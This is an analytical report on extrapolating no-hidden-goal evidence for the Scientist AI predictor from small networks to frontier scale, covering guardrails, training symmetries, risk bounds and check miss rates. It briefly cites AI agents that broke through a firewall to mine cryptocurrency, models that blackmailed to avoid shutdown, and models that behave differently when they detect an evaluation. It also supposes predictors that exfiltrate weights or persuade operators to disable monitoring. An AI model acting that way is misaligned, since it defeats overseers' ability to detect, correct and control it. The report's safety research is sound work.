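# Extrapolating evidence that an AI predictor has no goals from small models to frontier scale

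## Predictors without goals and what is being extrapolated

In AI safety research, a predictor is an AI system that takes a statement about the world and outputs only the probability that the statement is true. Some researchers want very capable AI to take this form because most scenarios in which people lose control of an AI involve a system pursuing its own goals, and a predictor is meant to have none.

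It is hard to establish whether a real predictor has no goals. A modern AI system is a neural network, a large collection of numerical weights that a training procedure adjusts until the outputs score well. Nobody writes the weights by hand, and they could contain a hidden goal, meaning an unspecified tendency to choose outputs for the outcomes they bring about. Researchers have tests and inspection methods to look for such a tendency, but can mostly validate these methods only on small networks, where they can work out the right answer or trace the whole computation. The worrying systems are at frontier scale, the scale of the largest current models, so a safety case for a large predictor relies on extrapolating from small ones.

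The Scientist AI proposal makes the problem most concrete. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) sets out the original plan, and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives it a mathematical form.

### The Scientist AI design

The predictor's target is a Bayesian posterior. A prior, $P_0$, spreads probability over candidate explanations of the world and favours short ones, so that each extra bit of description halves an explanation's weight. Bayes' rule then reweights the explanations by how well they fit a dataset $D_n$, which gives every statement $y$ in a context $x$ a definite probability:

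$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n)$$

Training pushes the predictor's answer, $Q(y \mid x)$, towards that number. *The Case for Scientist AI*, a post by LawZero, the organisation developing the design, gives the example of a predictor that outputs 0.05 for the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030.

Nobody can compute such a posterior exactly for interesting questions. It is easy to calculate how likely wet grass is given rain, but harder to calculate how likely rain is given wet grass, because that requires summing over snow, sleet, sprinklers and every other cause that the question leaves out. An inference network replaces the sum with one quick computation, since most of the computation happens during training.

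Most text records what somebody said, which may be false, so a step called contextualization first rewrites it as a record that a named source made a claim. For example, "The Earth is flat" becomes "the Flat Earth Society wrote that the Earth is flat". The original claim becomes a latent variable, a statement whose truth nobody observed and the predictor has to infer. Only direct measurements, executed computations and proven statements enter the data as facts. Bengio and colleagues specify what contextualization must achieve but don't give a finished algorithm for it.

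Two further parts surround the predictor. The Explainer is a second trained model, and it proposes latent statements that bear on a query. For a mathematical conjecture it might propose a proof sketch. The predictor judges whether the proposed statements are true and what follows if they are, and the system averages over several such proposals $z_1, \dots, z_K$:

$$\hat{Q}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} Q(y \mid x, z_k)$$

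The guardrail decides whether to release the answer. It queries the predictor for the probability of a designated harm if the system releases the answer and if it stays silent. It withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, by at least a set threshold. In LawZero's toy example, a user asks whether a procedure would yield five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that the procedure would work and a 30% chance of harm from releasing that figure, and the guardrail withholds the prediction. If the chance of harm under silence were 1%, for example, releasing the figure would raise the log-odds by about 3.7.

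The predictor also produces the harm estimate, so a hidden goal in it could distort both the answer and the guardrail, which gives no independent protection against such a goal. Bengio and colleagues reply that serious harm would take many coordinated underestimates. They prove a bound on how often training produces a predictor that makes them, under assumptions about how rare such predictors are.

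### Predicting an agent and being one

A useful predictor must be able to forecast what liars, planners and power-seekers will do. That alone does not make it one of them, just as a criminologist can predict a burglary without being a burglar. An honest forecast depends only on the evidence, whereas an agent's forecast also depends on what the forecast will cause.

Accuracy cannot always distinguish a predictor with goals from one without. LawZero gives the example of a footballer on Brazil's World Cup team who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game, making his forecast correct. In a simpler example from Bengio and colleagues, a number moves one step left or right at each tick. If the published probability of a right step is between 1/4 and 3/4, it becomes the true probability, so any forecast in that range is correct. Using forecasts in this range, a predictor could steer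 the number to 5 by predicting "probably right" whenever it is below 5 and "probably left" whenever it is above 5, and still be perfectly calibrated.

The proposed criterion is a symmetry: if the possible futures are shuffled in a way that leaves the past and the prior probabilities unchanged, a predictor with no stake in the outcome should give correspondingly shuffled answers. In the example, swapping left and right is such a shuffle, so a predictor that meets the criterion must match any pull towards the right at position $z$ with an equal pull towards the left at $-z$. Herding towards 5 violates this but, as the paper points out, herding towards 0 does not, so the criterion misses some steering even in a toy world. The paper also describes the criterion as a specification, not a practical test to run on a trained network from outside, which is one reason indirect checks matter so much.

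The proposal describes agency as having three pillars: affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A scale can only display weights, while a language model with internet access can send emails. Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer one outcome over another, all else being equal. A chess engine has this capacity, and so, in a minimal sense, does a classifier whose designers count errors on one class double. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues claimed that removing any one pillar would be enough to protect against most loss-of-control risks. In *The Scientist AI*, an overview from LawZero, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues claim only that it substantially reduces the risks.

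The softer wording seems right. The design lets intelligence grow as far as it can. It limits the predictor's affordances to reporting probabilities, but people act on those probabilities, so the predictor still has some influence on the world. The argument for the design depends mostly on the predictor's lack of goal-directedness, the property that is hardest to inspect.

### Where a hidden goal could come from

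The most familiar way for a network to acquire goals is imitation. A language model learns to continue human text, and humans write with purposes, including staying alive. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* argues that this first stage of training introduces goal-directed behaviour and that reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs for their results, strengthens it. Its evidence includes an incident at Alibaba, where an AI agent opened a connection out through the company's firewall and diverted computing capacity to mining cryptocurrency, and an Anthropic experiment in which several models threatened with shutdown resorted to blackmail. LawZero grants that the experiments it cites had contrived elements. The Claude model stopped blackmailing once the researchers told it to put ethical principles first. These cases show that goals nobody specified can appear in trained networks, but the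 systems were all language models, mostly running as agents, so the cases provide no estimate of how often such goals appear in networks that learn to approximate a posterior.

Contextualization is supposed to keep the predictor from picking up drives from human text, since "A wrote that she does not want to die" is a fact about A. The predictor must still model A's wish to explain why she wrote it, so its weights will contain machinery for representing drives. The claim is that nothing in training gives that machinery control of the output. The 2026 design also starts from random weights rather than a pretrained language model. The short-term guardrail in the 2025 plan starts from an existing frontier model, so it could inherit whatever tendencies that model has absorbed.

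Feedback from deployment is a separate danger. If developers trained a predictor on the measured accuracy of its published forecasts, forecasts that made the world easier to predict would score higher, and training would favour steering the world even though nobody asked for it. Bengio and colleagues forbid any such signal. The dataset stays fixed during a training run, and the consequences of the predictor's answers can enter only as ordinary records in a later run's data. The rule covers human choices as well as code, so a team would break it by choosing between two saved versions of a network based on their error after deployment.

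The third source would remain even if developers obeyed all of these rules. Training might produce an inner optimiser, a procedure inside the weights that searches for outputs that score well by some standard. A predictor could plausibly contain some kind of search, because comparing possible moves would help a network forecast a strong chess player's next move. The worry is that such a search comes to select the network's own answers by their effects. Bengio and colleagues answer that an optimiser of this kind would either show up in the Explainer's stated reasoning or have to maintain a coherent pattern of errors, which the training objective penalises. They concede that the stated reasoning could miss beliefs that are never put into words. The argument about errors depends on how heavily training penalises those particular errors, and some error always remains at finite scale.

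### Three things that grow

"Scale" in this setting covers more than the number of weights.

The first kind of growth is in the network and its training. Because the predictor can learn from synthetic examples that the system generates for itself, Bengio and colleagues expect computation to be the only constraint on training. They argue that more computation makes the network safer by bringing it closer to the single correct posterior, but this argument is about what happens as computation grows without bound. Fornasiere and colleagues describe training as a path from a random network, which is too incoherent to hold a goal, to an ideal posterior, which has none. They consider both endpoints harmless and see the difficulty in between, where training might introduce goals. Every network that anyone will actually build is between those endpoints. The chance of a hidden goal could therefore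 rise with scale for a long stretch before it falls, and small networks might all be on the early part of that curve.

The hypothesis space, the set of candidate explanations over which the predictor spreads its probability, also grows. Twenty yes-or-no statements have about a million joint settings, which a computer can enumerate. With three hundred statements, there are about $2 \times 10^{90}$, and nobody can list the explanations and confirm that the network assigns them appropriate probabilities. Bengio and colleagues compare the search for good theories to mapping mountains with only an altimeter, where a whole range can go unnoticed. A larger space also contains more explanations that involve scheming agents. The designers expect the prior to suppress these, since ten extra bits of "agentic instructions" cut an explanation's prior weight by a factor of 1,024, but they call for more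 research on the threat. They also acknowledged in 2025 that researchers had tried the underlying inference methods only on short, domain-specific theories, with networks far smaller than frontier models.

Test-time computation, the work spent on a query after training, can increase without changing the weights. The predictor can answer in one pass, or the Explainer can generate long arguments for the predictor to score and average. Bengio and colleagues use the same symbol, $Q$, for both kinds of answer. This is convenient mathematically, but it hides the fact that checking only the one-pass answers does not test the system that reasons at length.

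### The form of the inference

Write $s$ for a point on all three of these scales together. Let $h(s)$ be the probability that training at scale $s$ produces a network with a hidden goal, and let $m(s)$ be the miss rate of some check, the probability that it finds nothing although a hidden goal is present. Assume for simplicity that the check never raises a false alarm. A clean result can then arise in two ways. Either a goal is present and the check missed it, with probability $hm$, or there was no goal, with probability $1-h$. By Bayes' rule,

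$$P(\text{hidden goal} \mid \text{clean result}) = \frac{hm}{hm + 1 - h}$$

As an invented example, suppose a small network has a hidden goal with probability $h = 0.01$ and the check misses a hidden goal with probability $m = 0.05$. Of 10,000 such networks, 100 would have a hidden goal and the check would miss 5 of them, so 5 of the 9,905 clean results would be wrong, or about 0.0005. If $h$ were 0.05 and $m$ were 0.5 at a larger scale, the probability of a hidden goal after a clean result would be about 0.026, some fifty times higher, even though the researcher would see the same result.

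| $h$ | $m$ | Alarms per 10,000 networks | Clean results per 10,000 | Hidden goals among the clean | Probability of a hidden goal after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 95 | 9,905 | 5 | 0.0005 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 475 | 9,525 | 25 | 0.0026 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 50 | 9,950 | 50 | 0.0050 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 250 | 9,750 | 250 | 0.026 |
| 0.05 | 0.81 | 95 | 9,905 | 405 | 0.041 |

Raising $h$ alone multiplies the risk by about five, and raising $m$ alone by about ten. The last row has the same alarm rate as the first, but the risk behind a clean result is about eighty times greater. Alarms occur at the rate $h(1-m)$, so even a researcher who could train and check thousands of networks at the larger scale would learn only that product. The alarm rate could stay steady while goals become more common and the check gets worse. In practice a developer trains one frontier network, or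 a handful. Twenty clean results in a row would have a probability of about 0.83 in the first row and 0.60 in the fourth, so even that many would hardly distinguish the two cases.

Extrapolation therefore needs separate grounds for $h$ and for $m$. An argument about $h$ has to explain why training would or would not produce hidden goals at the larger scale, and measurements of goal-directedness across model sizes might support it. The theorem of Bengio and colleagues is such an argument, but it bounds something slightly different, the chance of a predictor whose guarded deployment adds more than a set amount of risk. That criterion might exclude a predictor with a weak hidden goal and include one that makes coordinated errors without having a goal.

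An argument about $m$ has to concern the check. To estimate a miss rate, researchers need networks that they know contain a hidden goal, either because they planted it or because they confirmed it by an independent method. Both are easiest in small networks. The estimate then applies to the goals in those networks, while $m(s)$ is an average over the goals that training at scale $s$ actually produces. Planted goals may be cruder than those. There is also reason to expect $h$ and $m$ to worsen together. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that current models can detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour, and a network capable enough to pursue a goal across many queries is more likely to have that ability. A miss rate estimated from networks too small to recognise a test would then be too low for the networks in which a hidden goal would do most harm.

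## Whether theory makes dangerous predictors rarer as models grow

If a mathematical argument showed that hidden goals become rarer with scale, a safety case would depend less on checks, because $h(s)$ would be small whatever the miss rate. Bengio and colleagues make roughly this argument. They claim that dangerous predictors are rare among those that fit the data equally well, and that nothing in training favors them.

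The designers first specify a harmful event $H$, such as the system copying its weights to an outside server or persuading its operators to disable monitoring. Let $a_H(Q)$ be the increase in the log-odds of $H$ when the predictor runs behind its guardrail, compared with when the system never answers anything. A predictor is "dangerous" if $a_H(Q)$ exceeds a limit, $A_{\text{safe}}$, which the designers also choose. A predictor whose hidden goal has no bearing on $H$ therefore counts as safe, and each further harm needs its own bound. The argument covers only harms that require many coordinated errors or very large errors.

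*Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025), a talk on the same research programme, illustrates the idea with the game of Go. Suppose about one move in a hundred is good enough and a game takes about a hundred moves. A player who moves at random then wins with probability $0.01^{100}$, or $10^{-200}$. Predictors that steer people towards a difficult outcome should be similarly rare, so training is unlikely to produce one by chance. This argument holds only if nothing in training favours such predictors. Developers can train networks to play Go extremely well, rare as such play is among random players, because the training rewards winning.

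### Training with no stake in the outcome

Consequence-invariant training is supposed to meet that condition. It applies the shuffling symmetry to the training procedure instead of the finished predictor. Let $\sigma$ be a shuffle of possible futures that the symmetry allows, such as swapping heads and tails in all future coin flips. If training moves a predictor $Q$ to $Q'$ with some probability, it must move the shuffled version of $Q$ to the shuffled version of $Q'$ with the same probability:

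$$\Pr(\sigma Q \to \sigma Q') = \Pr(Q \to Q')$$

The training objective must also give $Q$ and $\sigma Q$ the same score, which excludes rewards for outcomes. Suppose two predictors are equally accurate, but the objective scores the first higher because its forecasts tend to bring about event $E_1$ and not the equally likely $E_2$. Swapping $E_1$ and $E_2$ should reverse their ranking. The symmetry requires the scores to stay the same, so such an objective violates it.

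Bengio and colleagues prove that the exact posterior has the symmetry. They don't require networks to have it throughout training, because any network with lopsided errors breaks it, and a randomly initialised network almost certainly does.

This premise extrapolates better than most because a developer can enforce the ban on rewarding consequences in the training code at any model size. The exact symmetry is harder to guarantee. When gradient descent corrects a network's answer to one sentence, it also shifts the answers to similarly worded sentences, and the shuffle does not necessarily preserve similarity of wording. Ordinary training would therefore probably satisfy the symmetry only approximately. Bengio and colleagues call the symmetry a strong requirement that is difficult to test from outside, and they leave its exact relation to the ban for future work.

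### Loss bands and the bound

Training could still favour dangerous predictors by coincidence after the direct signal is removed. To address this, Bengio and colleagues sort predictors by loss, which measures how far their answers are from the posterior, and divide the range of losses into narrow bands of equal width.

Draw networks at random from the distribution that training starts from, keep those whose loss falls in a given band, and find the fraction that are dangerous. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest such fraction in any band. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is a cap on how many times more common dangerous predictors are among trained networks in a band than among random networks in the same band. Write $\nu_t(\text{dangerous})$ for the probability that the predictor is dangerous at training step $t$. Theorem 5.26 states that at every step,

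$$\nu_t(\text{dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \, R_{\text{shell}}$$

The proof starts with a single band, where the fraction of trained networks that are dangerous is at most $C_{\text{bad}}$ times the fraction of random networks that are dangerous. The fraction for random networks is at most $R_{\text{shell}}$, so the fraction for trained networks is at most $C_{\text{bad}} R_{\text{shell}}$. This bound holds in every band, so it also holds for the average over the bands that training visits. For example, if at most one random network in a billion were dangerous in every band, and training made dangerous networks at most a thousand times more common, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

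All the difficulty is in showing that the two numbers are small. Bengio and colleagues use the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot to illustrate why $R_{\text{shell}}$ might be tiny. For the chatbot to gradually harm 100 users, the guardrail might have to wrongly approve 100 turns with each of them, making 10,000 errors. If one predictor in a hundred made any given error and the errors were independent, the fraction making all of them would be $10^{-20{,}000}$. They note that the 1% is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. But a realistic estimate of $R_{\text{shell}}$ does depend on how the errors are correlated, and one mechanism inside a network could produce all 10,000.

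### What growth does to the bound

A refinement, Theorem B.10, breaks the bound for a single band $B$ into parts:

$$\nu_t(\text{dangerous} \mid B) \le \exp\left[K_B(t) + K_B^{\mu} + \ln N_H(B) - d_B \Psi_B\right]$$

The last term, the sparsity exponent, makes the bound small. In it, $d_B$ is the number of independent ways in which predictors in the band can differ, and $\Psi_B$ is a rate that depends on how unusual a dangerous pattern of errors is. The other terms raise the bound. $N_H(B)$ counts the different patterns of error that could cause the harm. $K_B^{\mu}$ measures how far random initialisation favours dangerous predictors compared with an even spread over the band. $K_B(t)$ measures how strongly the features that training responds to, such as gradients and curvature, pick out dangerous predictors by accident.

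Bengio and colleagues expect $d_B$ to be astronomically large, and they expect $K_B(t)$ and $\ln N_H(B)$ to grow only with $m_H$, the much smaller number of independent errors that the harm requires. If so, the sparsity exponent should easily outweigh those two terms.

The dimension $d_B$ is the number of queries, not the number of network weights. A predictor that answers a million queries is a point in a million-dimensional space, whatever the size of its network. Network size matters indirectly, because small changes to a network's $p$ weights can move its answers in at most $p$ independent directions. Adding weights might therefore raise the effective dimension, up to the number of queries.

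Lemma B.5 gives a special case in which it is possible to calculate the effect of dimension. It treats a loss band as the surface of a sphere centred on the posterior, with predictors spread evenly over the surface. The direction from the centre to a predictor describes how its errors are distributed across queries. The danger score $v$ is the share of the squared error that falls in the $m$ harm-relevant dimensions, and its average is $m/d$. The lemma bounds the chance of a score at least as high as $v$, for $v$ above the average:

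$$\Pr(\text{score} \ge v) \le \exp\left[-\frac{d}{2}\,D\!\left(v \,\Big\|\, \frac{m}{d}\right)\right], \qquad D(a\|b) = a\ln\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}$$

This inequality appears to have the two arguments of $D$ in the wrong order. The proof uses the standard Chernoff bound for a Beta distribution, which contains $D(m/d \,\|\, v)$. With 10 harm-relevant dimensions out of 1,000 and a threshold of 0.1, the exact probability is about $6 \times 10^{-18}$. The printed formula gives an upper bound of $e^{-72}$, or about $4 \times 10^{-32}$, which is too low by a factor of about $10^{14}$.

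The correction weakens the bound without changing how it depends on scale. Bengio and colleagues give no numerical examples for the lemma, so the figures below are this report's own illustrations. They all assume 10 harm-relevant dimensions.

| Score needed for danger | Dimensions | Bound as printed | Corrected bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,000 | $e^{-72}$ | $e^{-36}$ |
| 0.1 | 10,000 | $e^{-1{,}833}$ | $e^{-498}$ |
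| Three times the average | 1,000 | 0.0014 | 0.010 |
| Three times the average | 10,000 | 0.0015 | 0.011 |
| Three times the average | 1,000,000 | 0.0015 | 0.011 |

The claim that larger spaces are safer depends on an assumption about how the threshold for danger scales. If a predictor is dangerous only when at least a tenth of its total squared error falls on harm-relevant queries, growth makes dangerous predictors vanishingly rare. If the threshold is only three times the average share, growth does not make them rarer, because the average share falls as dimensions are added, which lowers the threshold too.

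The paper's own training objective gives some reason to expect the less favourable scaling. That objective is an average of losses over individual queries. Suppose the average squared error in a band is $\bar{e}$, and the harm needs an average squared error of $e_H$ on each of $m$ queries. On a sphere, the required share of the total is

$$\frac{m\,e_H}{d\,\bar{e}} = \frac{e_H}{\bar{e}} \times \frac{m}{d}$$

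This is a fixed multiple of the average share, so lowering the average loss helps, but adding queries at the same average loss doesn't. If the harm requires ten times the average error instead of three, the corrected bound falls from 0.011 to about $3 \times 10^{-15}$. On this reading, a large model would be safer because it is more accurate, not because its space of possible answers is bigger.

Under the same scaling, the sparsity exponent and the terms that Bengio and colleagues hope it will dominate are all proportional to $m$. With ten harm-relevant dimensions and a multiple of three, the corrected exponent is about 4.5. Accidental enrichment by a factor of ninety would cancel it, even if every other term were zero.

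The even spread over a sphere is also an idealisation. Real loss landscapes have flat directions, along which a predictor's answers change but its loss barely does. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the exponent can collapse if harm-relevant errors lie along flat directions that contain a large share of the predictors. Average loss could then fall steadily with scale while errors on a few obscure safety questions hardly changed. To prevent this, they require training to give safety-relevant queries at least a minimum weight. The minimum protects these queries as a group, but a particular harm could still receive very little of the weight.

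### Why nobody can measure the constants

Bengio and colleagues say that neither $R_{\text{shell}}$ nor $C_{\text{bad}}$ can be computed directly in practice, so they propose a way to test claims about them. Researchers would run many random initialisations and many independent training runs to learn which losses each produces. Red teams would then search for dangerous predictors in narrow loss bands, especially those where training ends up. Finding many would refute a claim that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small, but certifying the claim would take a structural argument or carefully calibrated sampling, because a failed search is not enough.

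Even refutation is difficult. A deliberate search could find a thousand dangerous predictors that are still a negligible fraction of a very large space, so the researchers would need to know how the search method samples that space. They would also need a way to recognise dangerous predictors. The definition of $a_H(Q)$ uses the exact posterior, which nobody can compute for a large system, so they would have to rely on a check that misses some dangerous predictors.

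Sampling networks at random would avoid the first difficulty, but $R_{\text{shell}}$ concerns random networks that already have the same loss as a trained one, and these are too rare to find this way. If a dataset had 32 yes-or-no labels and a random network had a 50% chance of getting each one right, about one network in four billion would fit them all. Random networks do better than that on structured data, but the probability of fitting every label still falls sharply as the dataset grows. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, report that earlier experiments by Peleg and Hein, which drew random weights until a network fit its training data, used at most 32 examples. They consider the method infeasible for larger datasets. For a frontier predictor, $R_{\text{shell}}$ would be the ratio of two probabilities that are both far too small to estimate by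 drawing random networks.

Bengio and colleagues mention statistical physics as a possible source of less direct ways to sample. Pakman and colleagues used one such technique, the Wang–Landau algorithm. It walks randomly through settings of the weights and penalises combinations of training and test accuracy that it has already visited, until it visits all the combinations about equally often. The accumulated penalties then show how much of the weight space each combination occupies. The networks had between about 76,000 and 152,000 weights, each restricted to two values, and the largest training set had 600 images. Each step required evaluating the network on every training and test image. The method improves on guessing, but these networks are far smaller than a language-scale predictor.

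### Whether training resembles random sampling

$C_{\text{bad}}$ would be close to 1 if training picked networks within a loss band much as random sampling does. The most relevant evidence comes from the small-network experiments, which measured how trained and randomly sampled networks behave on new data but did not look for dangerous behaviour.

In the main experiment of *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) trained a network with two hidden layers a million times, from different random starting points, to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. Each run used the same 10,000 training images and stopped when the network made no training errors. They identified each trained network by the labels it gave to 100 test images, which can be labelled in about $10^{30}$ ways. They then compared how often each labelling appeared with how often it would appear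 if one drew random weights and kept only the networks that fit the training data. Drawing such networks was infeasible, so they estimated the second frequency with a Gaussian process, an approximation that becomes exact for infinitely wide networks.

The two distributions agreed closely. The same few tens of labellings accounted for 90% of the probability in both, and the two probabilities for each labelling typically differed by less than a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88% for trained networks and 1.61% for the random-sampling estimate. Mingard and colleagues found similar correlations for other architectures, datasets and training algorithms. They concluded that the network's built-in biases, more than any special property of gradient descent, explain why trained networks generalise well.

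This supports a modest $C_{\text{bad}}$ for common outcomes, but the theorem requires a modest value for extremely rare ones. About 2.3% of the training runs, or about 23,000, produced labellings that never appeared in a million draws from the random-sampling estimate. Their absence may be a harmless effect of finite sampling. But dangerous predictors would belong to a similar tail, and if one were rare enough under random sampling, training could make it a billion times more common and a million runs could still miss it. Mingard and colleagues could only conjecture that training suppresses high-error functions as strongly as random sampling does.

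Pakman and colleagues describe two later results that appear to conflict. Peleg and Hein found that randomly sampled networks generalised worse than trained ones. Yang and colleagues estimated the density of solutions on larger datasets and found that typical low-loss networks often did at least as well as trained ones. Pakman and colleagues tested training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images and found that the advantage of gradient descent over random sampling generally shrank as the data grew, which would reconcile the two results. This trend is mildly encouraging for large models, because it suggests that training becomes more like random sampling with more data. Model size may have a different effect, since in one of the examples from Yang and colleagues the advantage of typical networks disappeared once the network was wide enough.

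The same literature suggests that an estimate of the other constant, $R_{\text{shell}}$, may not carry over from one architecture to another. Mingard and colleagues found that random weights strongly favour simple functions, and that the probabilities of functions that fit the training data perfectly could vary over hundreds of orders of magnitude. *Neural Redshift* (Teney et al., 2024) attributes this preference to how a network's weights determine its function. Teney and colleagues also retested an earlier finding that random networks with low training loss generalise well. It held when they changed the loss function, but not when they replaced the network with a design that lacked the preference.

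A preference for simplicity makes dangerous predictors less likely if they are complicated, but more likely if a short rule can generate all their errors. In the chatbot example, specifying 10,000 separate errors at odds of one in a hundred each takes about 66,000 bits. A rule such as "understate the risk whenever the user seems isolated" might take a thousand bits once the network has the relevant concepts. If each bit halves the probability, the rule has a probability of about $10^{-301}$, compared with $10^{-20{,}000}$ for the separate errors. That is still negligible on its own, but a network that already models strategic behaviour for honest purposes might need only a small further change to start behaving strategically.

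### Learned optimisers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) makes a related argument. A network can do well on a narrow task with a collection of specific heuristics. As tasks become harder and more varied, the collection has to grow, and at some point a single general procedure that searches for a good answer becomes more compact. Training that favours compact, general solutions would then favour these learned optimisers, and larger networks have more room to represent them. On this argument, $h(s)$ could rise with scale for the same reasons that capability does.

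Bengio and colleagues reply that the origin of the errors does not matter, because an inner optimiser, an ordinary approximation error and a mistaken belief in a hidden strategic actor would all have to produce the same coordinated pattern of wrong answers to bring about $H$. The theorem counts predictors by that pattern, so it already includes those that contain optimisers. Training can favour them only through accidental correlation, which $K_B(t)$ measures.

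The reply is correct by definition, but the disagreement is then about the size of $K_B(t)$. If search lowers loss, training will select for search, and researchers have found learned search in some networks. If networks that contain search are also more likely to be dangerous, then training that legitimately rewards search also favors dangerous networks. This correlation would be accidental, since nobody rewarded harm, but it could be large and could grow with the difficulty of the task. The objection is weakest where it links search to danger. Searching for the best explanation of some data is different from searching for answers that change the world, and the case for consequence-invariant training is that it does nothing to push a network from the first kind of search to the second.

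Bengio and colleagues suggest taking predictors with matching loss, using a proxy to label some of them dangerous, and testing whether gradients, curvature or other features available to training predict the label. Successful prediction would indicate a large $K_B(t)$. Repeating the test at several model sizes would show whether the problem gets worse with scale, at least for the kinds of danger the proxy captures.

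### The result in the limit

For readers who doubt that $C_{\text{bad}}$ is small, Bengio and colleagues offer a simpler fallback that doesn't use it. If training brings the predictor ever closer to the exact posterior as computation grows, the guarded system should approach the behaviour of a guarded posterior:

$$\lim_{t \to \infty} a_H(Q_t) = a_H(P_n) \le A_{\text{safe}}$$

The equality depends on accuracy, and the paper's formal convergence assumption allows errors to persist on an ever smaller share of deployment queries. Accuracy on a rare class of dangerous queries could therefore improve slowly. The guardrail also uses a sharp cutoff, so when the posterior's estimate is exactly at that cutoff, even a tiny error can change whether the system releases an answer.

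The inequality is a separate assumption that even a perfectly honest predictor, used behind this guardrail throughout its deployment, adds no more than the permitted risk. The guardrail checks one answer at a time, but the risk from many individually acceptable answers can add up. If each of a thousand answers raised the log-odds of harm by 0.01 and the increases accumulated, the total increase would be 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000. Bengio and colleagues say developers must check or assume this condition for each harm and each way of deploying the system.

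The limit result also includes no rate of convergence, so a developer cannot use it to work out how much computation would bring a particular predictor below $A_{\text{safe}}$, or whether the risk would rise before falling.

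## Small inference networks checked against an exact answer

When the hypothesis space is small enough, researchers can compute the exact posterior and compare it with the network's answers to the same queries, so they don't have to estimate how rare dangerous predictors are. This is the strongest check available because it doesn't require a theory of what a hidden goal looks like inside a network.

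### What a match proves

Suppose a network's answer to every possible query matches the exact posterior. Even if the network contains a search procedure or a representation of some preferred future, its outputs are the same as those of a plain probability calculation, so it cannot use its answers to steer anyone.

A match on a sample of queries proves less. If a network answers a fraction $q$ of queries wrongly, then $N$ randomly chosen test queries will include none of them with probability

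$$m = (1-q)^N$$

The check can miss a network that rarely deviates from the exact answer. With 2,000 test queries, the probability of finding no deviations is about 0.14 for a network that deviates on one query in a thousand, and 0.998 for one that deviates on one in a million. A widely used predictor might answer a billion queries, so even the rarer deviation would affect a thousand answers. These probabilities assume that deviations are as common in the test as in deployment, which would be false if the network could recognise a test.

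Several of the studies below mainly compare entropy, the amount of uncertainty in a distribution. A safety check has to compare the probabilities themselves, because a network could match the posterior's entropy perfectly while reversing its conclusion. For example, a forecast with a 90% chance of harm and one with a 10% chance both have an entropy of 0.47 bits.

### Distributions over causal graphs

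*Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks* (Deleu, Góis and colleagues, 2022) made such a comparison for causal graphs. The paper, which Bengio co-authored, is an early example of the kind of inference the Scientist AI would need. Each hypothesis is a directed acyclic graph, a set of variables joined by arrows from cause to effect with no loops. Given measurements of the variables, the network should generate each graph with a frequency equal to its posterior probability.

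The inference network is a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, which builds an object step by step and learns to produce each object with probability proportional to a given score. The score of a graph $G$ is its prior probability times the probability of the data if $G$ is right, $R(G) = P(G)\,P(D \mid G)$, which is proportional to the posterior by Bayes' rule. The network starts with no arrows and at each step either adds one or stops. With two variables there are three possible graphs: no arrow, $X \to Y$ and $Y \to X$. If their scores are 1, 2 and 1, a perfectly trained network stops immediately a quarter of the time, adds $X \to Y$ half the time and adds $Y \to X$ a quarter of the time.

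Training enforces a condition on each step from a graph $G$ to a graph $G'$ with one more arrow:

$$R(G')\,P_B(G \mid G')\,P(\text{stop} \mid G) = R(G)\,P(G' \mid G)\,P(\text{stop} \mid G')$$

$P_B$ is a fixed rule for stepping backwards, such as removing one of the arrows at random. If the condition holds for every possible step, the network samples from the exact posterior. Training doesn't require listing all the graphs, so the method can run on problems where listing them is impossible.

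Deleu and colleagues checked the result on 20 randomly generated causal systems, each with five variables and 100 data points. With five variables, they could score all 29,281 possible graphs. For each pair of variables, they compared the exact and learned probabilities of a direct arrow, of a directed path, and of one variable belonging to the other's Markov blanket, the set of variables that, once known, makes all the others irrelevant to predicting it. The learned probabilities correlated strongly with the exact ones.

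Still, this compares only summaries of the distributions. Five variables give 50 distinct probabilities of these kinds, while a distribution over 29,281 graphs has 29,280 free parameters. For example, two arrows that each have a probability of one half might always appear together or never appear together, and the arrow probabilities would be the same in both cases.

Deleu and colleagues also report a larger test, on measurements of 11 proteins in immune cells. Earlier researchers had computed exact arrow probabilities for this problem by dynamic programming, which avoids listing the graphs. The score measured how well the probabilities ranked the arrows of an accepted reference graph above the rest, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The exact posterior scored 0.816 and the GFlowNet 0.700. Part of the gap may come from differences in set-up, because the exact figure comes from another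 study. But the problem was also harder, with more variables and 5,400 data points instead of 100. Deleu and colleagues found that larger datasets made training more difficult, because a single arrow can then change a graph's score enormously.

### Transformers with a known posterior

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, have been tested this way more often. *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced prior-data fitted networks, which train entirely on invented problems. A program draws a problem from the prior, generates a small dataset from it and hides one of the labels, and the network learns to predict the hidden label from the rest of the data. Müller and colleagues proved that the training loss equals the network's average divergence from the exact posterior, plus a constant. When the prior was a Gaussian process,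 a distribution over curves whose posterior has a formula, the network's means and confidence intervals were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones.

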